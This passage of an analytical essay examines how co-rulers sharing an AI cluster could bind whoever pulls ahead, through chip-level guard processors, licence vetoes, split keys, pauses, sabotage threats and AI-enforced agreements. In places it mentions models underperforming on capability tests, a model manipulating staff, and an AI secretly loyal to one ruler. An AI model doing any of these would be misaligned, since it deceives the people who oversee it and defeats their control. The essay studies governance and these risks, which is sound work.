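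Co-rulers would still face poor intelligence and an unclear threshold, but they might have only one target, a cluster a few kilometres from the presidential palace. Burdette and Demelash's estimate that war is unlikely in absolute terms therefore doesn't automatically apply to them.

The comparison between attackers may carry over better. The holder of a monopoly knows how strong he is, while his rivals have to guess, and he is likely to win. Like Sudduth's dictators, he attacks while he is strong because he expects his rivals to catch up. Both lines of research support the earlier warning about a ruler who controls the cluster and whose lead is about to shrink.

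But a temporary monopoly does not always lead to an attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it did not launch a preventive war in those years. The Soviet army in Europe would have inflicted enormous losses in such a war, even though only the United States had atomic bombs. A co-ruler with the only advanced AI might not face comparable resistance from the others.

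The newsletter Import AI infers from Burdette and Demelash's work that advisers who convince political leaders that powerful AI will change the world may also be making a preventive attack more likely. An engineer at the cluster who wants to warn the other two rulers would have the same problem. Early warning gives those rulers time to negotiate, but it also gives the ruler with the army time to attack while he is still strong.

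### Fights that rulers avoided

All of this evidence depends on what rulers chose to do, and rulers try to avoid fights they expect to lose. Suppose that in each of 100 ruling groups, one member could seize a large lead over his partners, and that trying would provoke a fight in 60 of them. In 50 of those 60, the member foresees the fight and holds back. The members in the other 50 groups go ahead, and 10 of them misjudge their partners and have to fight. A historian who studied only the attempts would find 10 fights in 50 cases and put the risk of a fight at 20%, when the risk across all 100 groups was 60%.

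Sudduth's data on purges have the same kind of selection bias. If dictators mostly purge when it is safe, the record will contain many purges and few coups in response. A dictator who took this as proof that purges are safe could be overthrown, as Sharif was. Data on power sharing have a similar gap, because partners who foresee trouble may refuse to rule together, and lists of coups and civil wars don't include them. OpenAI's founders similarly failed to agree on a company in 2017.

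Detailed case studies can mislead in the other direction because they tend to cover rivalries that ended badly. Researchers interviewed hundreds of people about Congo because the break there led to one of the deadliest wars since 1945. They would be unlikely to write a book about a president who noticed the same suspicions in his cabinet and calmed them by giving a rival control of a second brigade.

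History is at least a rough guide to what a ruler who controls an AI cluster would do when he can choose whether to gain a lead over his partners, because past rulers had similar opportunities to hold back. If he has to order a large training run to gain the lead, he can see that his partners might attack, and he may delay the run or offer them a share. But if his researchers unexpectedly find a method that doubles the cluster's capability in a month, he gains the lead before he has decided whether it is worth the risk. His partners may then attack over a shift that a cautious ruler would have avoided, and such fights could be much more common than one would expect from history.

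## Locks, vetoes and other ways to bind the ruler who is ahead

If a surprise breakthrough can start a fight nobody planned, co-rulers have good reason to agree on limits before anyone pulls ahead. A limit can help by making the power shift smaller, a fight more damaging or a promise binding. In the earlier example, peace became impossible once the cluster ruler's chance of winning was due to rise by more than about 23 percentage points. A cap on training might hold the rise to 10 points. If each ruler stood to lose a fifth of the spoils in a fight instead of a tenth, peace would be possible with a rise of up to 44 points. If the ruler with the cluster could bind himself to an equal split, the size of the rise would not matter.

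Most proposals for binding the party that is ahead are meant for states or companies. If an agreement fails, a state still has its army and a company can go to court, but a co-ruler may have neither option.

### A guard processor on every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this guarantee processor. It can sign a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of compute to train", which a partner can check without seeing the model. It can also block jobs that break a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, a sensor triggers a circuit that wipes the chip's secret keys. A stricter version would also burn out microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

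The rules are software, and the processor accepts a new version only if the required parties have each signed it with their own digital key. Those parties could be the chip's owner alone, a group of states or, in this case, three rulers. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then stops until its owner installs the next one. This prevents owners from avoiding a new rule by keeping the old software.

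In April 2025 nobody had yet built the full design. Some commercial chips could already encrypt data while working on it, but Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some form of the idea would work, though they expected early versions to be less secure. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still repeated an estimate that development would take "several years". Co-rulers who expect a dangerous shift within a year can't wait that long, and the chips they already own have no guard processor.

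They would also have to trust whoever made the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two hostile blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that each has a strong reason to make them hard to open. Co-rulers could similarly have the army's engineers build ordinary locked cabinets around the cluster.

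Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. Sampling one in 1,000 would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored chips about 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10% of the time. A cheat would need a great many doctored chips to train a forbidden model, but perhaps only one to smuggle out the weights of an existing model.

Aarne and Petrie focus on states, but they say in a footnote that whoever controls the AI in a largely automated military controls the country. They think hardware guarantees could therefore be valuable at home, to protect the proper chain of command. In a ruling group, such guarantees would make drones obey the council rather than whichever member runs the cluster. Aarne and Petrie also point out that it is difficult to stop someone from replacing the guarded chip with an ordinary one when fighting starts.

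### What the rulers could ask the chips to enforce

Aarne and Petrie list several ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead. The table applies the main ones to co-rulers.

| Arrangement | How it would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on training compute, data or model size | Slows the leader's growth | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| Caps on measured capability | Limits what any model can do | Models may underperform on tests; more chips still run more copies |
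| Access that nobody can revoke | Makes the promise to share a model binding | Does not cover the next model |
| Mutual veto | Lets a weaker partner stop new training | The veto can itself become a weapon |
| One joint project | Leaves no rival project to race against | Someone still runs the building |

Caps on inputs are the easiest to set up. A cap on the total number of installed chips would not need the new hardware, because the rulers could track deliveries. But a ruler with spare chips could use them to run AI researchers that look for better training methods, so the cap would slow the research feedback loop but not stop it.

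Irrevocable access is a middle option between letting a partner use a model over a network and giving him a copy of the weights. With guarded chips, the partner could run the model privately on his own machines but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The ruler with the cluster would give away less than a copy of the weights, but could not later withdraw the partner's access.

The three rulers of the opening case arguably already have a joint project, since they share the cluster's output, but one of them operates it. Joint ownership does little for the other two unless they also share the control points.

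All of these arrangements require the leader to give up a lot. He would prefer to keep developing AI freely and promise only not to threaten anyone with it. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a promise can cover only the dangers people can foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appears, the others may be too weak to object. Co-rulers who are falling behind should therefore bargain for limits early, while they can still threaten the leader.

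### The veto and its signatures

In the simplest form of mutual veto, every chip needs a licence that expires, and each ruler must sign each renewal. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use such a veto often. It is valuable because it lets a lagging party credibly demand a slowdown or a share of the technology.

The length of the licence matters a great deal. In the earlier example of three rulers with powers of 4, 3 and 2, the leader's power doubled every six months, and after about eight weeks he could defeat both partners. If he had just renewed a three-month licence, he would reach that point five weeks before it expired. A weekly licence would stop him in time, but a week's illness or an unrelated quarrel could shut down the cluster.

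A ruler could also use a veto over every chip as a weapon. The ruler with the army could refuse to renew the chips' licences, wait for the cluster's drones and the police computers to shut down, and then send in his soldiers, who can fight without licensed chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying a veto only to chips used for research and letting other chips keep running approved models. This version seems much better for co-rulers, because a refusal would stop the next training run without disarming anyone.

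When three rulers can't agree on new rules, any number of signatures required to extend the current ones creates a problem. If one signature is enough, a ruler can secretly extend the old rules on his own machines after agreeing to stricter ones. If two are required, a pair can refuse to sign until the third gives in to their demands. If all three are required, any one of them can halt everything by refusing to sign.

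Aarne and Petrie describe a worse failure. Suppose the ruler with the cluster finds a flaw that frees his chips from the rules. His partners write a repair, but it needs his signature and he refuses. His chips are now unrestricted, while theirs are still restricted. If he can also block the renewal of their software, their chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could lead major states to reject enforced rules. As a cruder remedy, co-rulers can have soldiers cut the cluster's power, but only while the soldiers can still reach the cables.

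### When cheating pays

To see when a party would keep to such an agreement, Aarne and Petrie use a small model with two equal sides. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side cheats, both race for dominance. Let W be the value of winning the race, R the risk that it ends in a disaster for both, and S the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no disaster. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. Cheating does not pay if

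W × (1 − R) × S < 1

With their example values of W = 1.5 and R = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as S is below 74%. If R is above 1 − 1/W, which is a third in this case, cheating doesn't pay even for someone certain to win the race. (The paper prints this last threshold as 1/W, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

Co-rulers may be much more tempted than this. If three rulers share equally and one of them values each extra bit of the spoils equally, ruling alone is worth three times his share. With the same 10% risk of disaster, he would cheat once he had a 37% chance of winning. His risk of a shared disaster is probably also lower, because arresting two colleagues is less likely to wreck the country than a race between great powers. Losing may also be worth more than 0. If W is 1.5 again but the loser can expect a retirement worth 0.3, the threshold falls from 74% to 68%.

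The model also gives a reason to prefer agreements that partners can check over ones that chips enforce. If the rulers only monitor one another and one cheats, the others can drop their own limits the same day, so S stays near 50%. If chips enforce the limits, the others may remain bound for weeks after the cheater has escaped his. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a few hours of rule-breaking could decide the outcome, which they did not find plausible between states when they wrote.

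One co-ruler could plausibly seize power before the others can respond, because an arrest takes an evening. Co-rulers might do best to combine inspectors and locks. Inspectors could watch training, which takes months and so leaves time to respond to a violation. Locks could enforce the rules on armed machines, because nobody would have time to respond if a ruler used them against the others.

### Splitting the keys

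Rulers can encrypt a model's weights and split the key so that none of them can decrypt the weights alone. In a standard method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each ruler receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two rulers can combine their points to work out the line and therefore the key, but a ruler with only one point learns nothing about the key.

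Nuclear powers already put locks on warheads to prevent unauthorised launches. Patell and Guest note that these locks restrain individuals but not the military as a whole, so they do little to reassure a foreign enemy. The precedent is more useful to co-rulers than to states, because co-rulers need protection from individuals.

But individuals are easier to coerce than states. Suppose the ruler with the cluster has a 60% chance of getting each partner's share by arrest, theft or threats, and the two attempts are independent. If any two shares open the file, he needs only one besides his own, and his chance is 84%. If all three are required, his chance is 36%. If he can arrest both partners at the same meeting, so that the two attempts succeed or fail together, his chance is 60% under either rule. Requiring all three shares also means that one sudden death could lock everyone out permanently,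 unless someone keeps a spare, and that person could then be coerced too.

Splitting the key protects the weights only until the rulers open the file. A running model is held in the cluster's memory, where an operator could copy it. The sealed enclosures would protect the weights while the model runs, because the weights could leave a chip only in encrypted form.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a US government project that divides authority among people rather than keys. A board of technical experts votes before and after the main stage of training, before staff use the model, and before the model gets wider permissions. Each time, the project needs a supermajority to go ahead. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run immediately through a designated colleague, who keeps away from the model in case it learns to manipulate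 people. The president can also order a halt through this colleague. Longer halts need approval from more senior people.

This plan makes work easy to stop and hard to restart, which should suit nervous partners. But it relies on Congress to give the board its powers, and the president would choose the members much as presidents choose nuclear safety regulators. Hastings-Woodhouse's report leaves the concentration of power out of scope.

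In a ruling group, the board's independence would depend on who appoints its members. Suppose each of three rulers names two members. If four votes out of six can approve a training run, two rulers can overrule the third. If approval takes five, each ruler has a veto as long as both his appointees stay loyal, but the ruler with the police could coerce them. The ruler with the army could also abuse the right to halt, by placing one engineer at the cluster to stop everything on the night of a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the danger of sabotage and considers letting staff only request a halt, which would be safer against plotters but slower in a real emergency.

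### What would make a promise of restraint believable

All these measures try to prevent a large lead or keep it under shared control. Patell and Guest consider the harder case where one side will get the lead anyway, and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that a pledge holds only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance.

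In the earlier example, an equal split from next year on is worth 9.5 to the ruler with the cluster. If his chance of winning rises to 80%, he can secure 13.3 by force. To deter him, the penalty for breaking his promise must therefore be at least 3.8, or nearly four years of the whole state's spoils. Public embarrassment is unlikely to hurt him that much.

An expensive gesture today doesn't help either. Suppose the ruler who is ahead gives away a palace to show goodwill. A ruler who secretly planned to seize everything would give it away even more readily, because he has more to gain if his partners decide not to attack. The palace is gone whatever he does next, so having given it away gives him no reason to keep his word. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. Even an honest ruler may think differently when he could take everything, and so may his successor.

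They find it more promising to make the leader put up something he would lose if he broke his promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A co-ruler could likewise keep part of the cluster abroad. The deposit would have to be large enough for its loss to matter to him. Chips are probably a better deposit than money, because AI could soon make today's fortune look small. The foreign host would also gain a great deal of influence over all three rulers, and it might prefer to sell its help to one of them.

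Weapons could have built-in limits on when or where they work. Patell and Guest discuss systems that fire only in response to an attack, and point out that either side could try to deceive such systems about who attacked first. A lock that depends only on location is simpler. Co-rulers could build drones that shut down inside one another's compounds, although the drones would still need protection from false location signals. States would need such locks on a large part of their arsenals, but co-rulers would need them on nearly every machine, because a few hundred unlocked ones could be enough for a coup.

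Patell and Guest also consider punishments that start automatically, citing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Any party to that agreement could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Co-rulers could write a similar rule under which a reported breach locks the accused ruler's research chips unless the whole council votes to release them. The other rulers would not need the courage to vote for punishment, but they would also be tempted to report breaches that never happened.

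These measures don't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest stress that rivals may be unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the leader will get one and whether he would abuse it. Modest reassurance may therefore be enough to keep a doubtful partner from attacking, particularly if he expects to catch up in a year or two.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The ruler with the cluster could also pause development for a while, and a recent decision by Anthropic gives some idea of how much that would help his partners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the company, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic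 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to safety work.

A six-week delay could give co-rulers enough time to respond to a leader. In the example with powers of 4, 3 and 2, the partners needed nine weeks to respond and had only eight. If the leader's power stopped growing for six weeks, they would have fourteen. But Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of its next model. A co-ruler who did the same could keep using and improving his existing models, so partners who counted on the full six weeks could have much less time than they expected.

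A pause like this binds nobody, since a co-ruler who announced one could restart the next morning. His partners would need access to the job records even to know that he had stopped. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, they would also learn little about his intentions, since a plotter would gladly lose six weeks to avoid an attack. This is no criticism of Anthropic, which was trying to make its models safer, not to reassure rivals that it would never dominate them.

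The company had itself argued in June that a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories joined in and could credibly show that they had slowed down (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). After a round of earlier pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Co-rulers also need pacing that they can predict and verify, and they have fewer people to check.

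Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. The 14-day waits would then add up to only twelve weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to between twelve and eighteen months.

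A short wait could be more useful inside a ruling group if the partners received each new model on the first day. They could spend two weeks using it to find security holes in their own networks before the ruler with the cluster used it to develop the next model.

Foreign competition limits how long anyone will pause. Amodei describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough, and argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. A co-ruler who wants to restart early will point to the foreign rival, and his partners may find it hard to tell whether he is worried about that rival or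 using it as an excuse.

### Threatening to wreck the cluster

Partners who can't lock the cluster can threaten to sabotage it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another with such threats, and called the result mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would expect the others to disable any AI project meant to dominate them, so none should try. The others could start by spying on the project, then quietly corrupt its training runs, hack its cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual veto as a less destructive version of the same idea.

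Critics doubt that states would behave like this, and the RAND essay discussed earlier gave several practical reasons. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette's group at the low end. They also object that a later essay by Hendrycks and a colleague claims states can't trust rivals with superhuman AI but doesn't consider whether a leader could earn that trust.

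Sabotage looks easier inside a ruling group, where there may be only one cluster and the partners may have people working in it. Suppose an equal peace is worth 10 to the ruler who runs the cluster. Trying to take over is worth 16 to him if nobody stops him and 4 if his partners wreck the cluster in time. He will hold back only if he thinks they have at least a 50% chance of stopping him.

The leader's obvious response is to arrest them first. To preserve the threat even then, the ruler with the army could station an officer near the power lines with orders to cut them if the ruler doesn't contact him for a day. That might work, but a broken telephone could then lead the officer to destroy what all three were trying to share. The threat would also be much weaker if the leader could soon replace the chips.

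The threat also requires the partners to keep the cluster vulnerable on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. Co-rulers could forbid bunkers and automated guards at the cluster, but that would leave it just as exposed to a foreign enemy.

### Letting an AI carry out the agreement

AI systems might be able to make promises that people can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI agents disputing a resource, which could be compute. Before they bargain, each can commit to a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail, and each can check what the other has committed to. These commitments can be conditional. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accepts no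 less than half.

An agent acting for the ruler with the cluster might commit to keeping the present shares for as long as the partners kept their side of the deal, a promise the ruler could not credibly make himself.

The ability to commit doesn't guarantee a settlement. If one agent has locked in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, each does whatever it planned to do if their demands were incompatible, which may be to fight. An agent may gain by committing early, before it knows what the other will accept. DiGiovanni simplifies by assuming two agents, no private information and fully credible commitments. None of these assumptions would hold for three rulers with secret research projects.

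The rulers could go further and give one AI control of the weapons, with instructions to defend the agreed shares against anyone who breaks the deal. The AI would not age or take bribes, and the rulers could train it together so that each could watch for tampering. They could accept this arrangement without trusting the AI completely, as long as they thought it a better prospect than fighting.

If that system were secretly loyal to one of them, that ruler would gain everything, and they would be training it on a cluster that belongs to the member they fear most. The arrangement would also have to survive the next generation of AI, which Patell and Guest explain would require each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous if it worked, because it would deliberately make the AI's goals hard to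 correct.

The rulers may also disagree about when to sign. The agreement would lock in the balance of power on the day they signed, so the ruler who expects to be stronger next year would rather wait, while his partners would want to sign at once.

The problem arose because the three rulers had no authority above them. An AI that could make all three obey would be such an authority. But as Boix and Svolik pointed out about human guarantors, rulers who submit to one no longer hold supreme power. The three could keep the right to overrule the AI by a joint vote, but if two votes were enough, two of them could turn the AI against the third.
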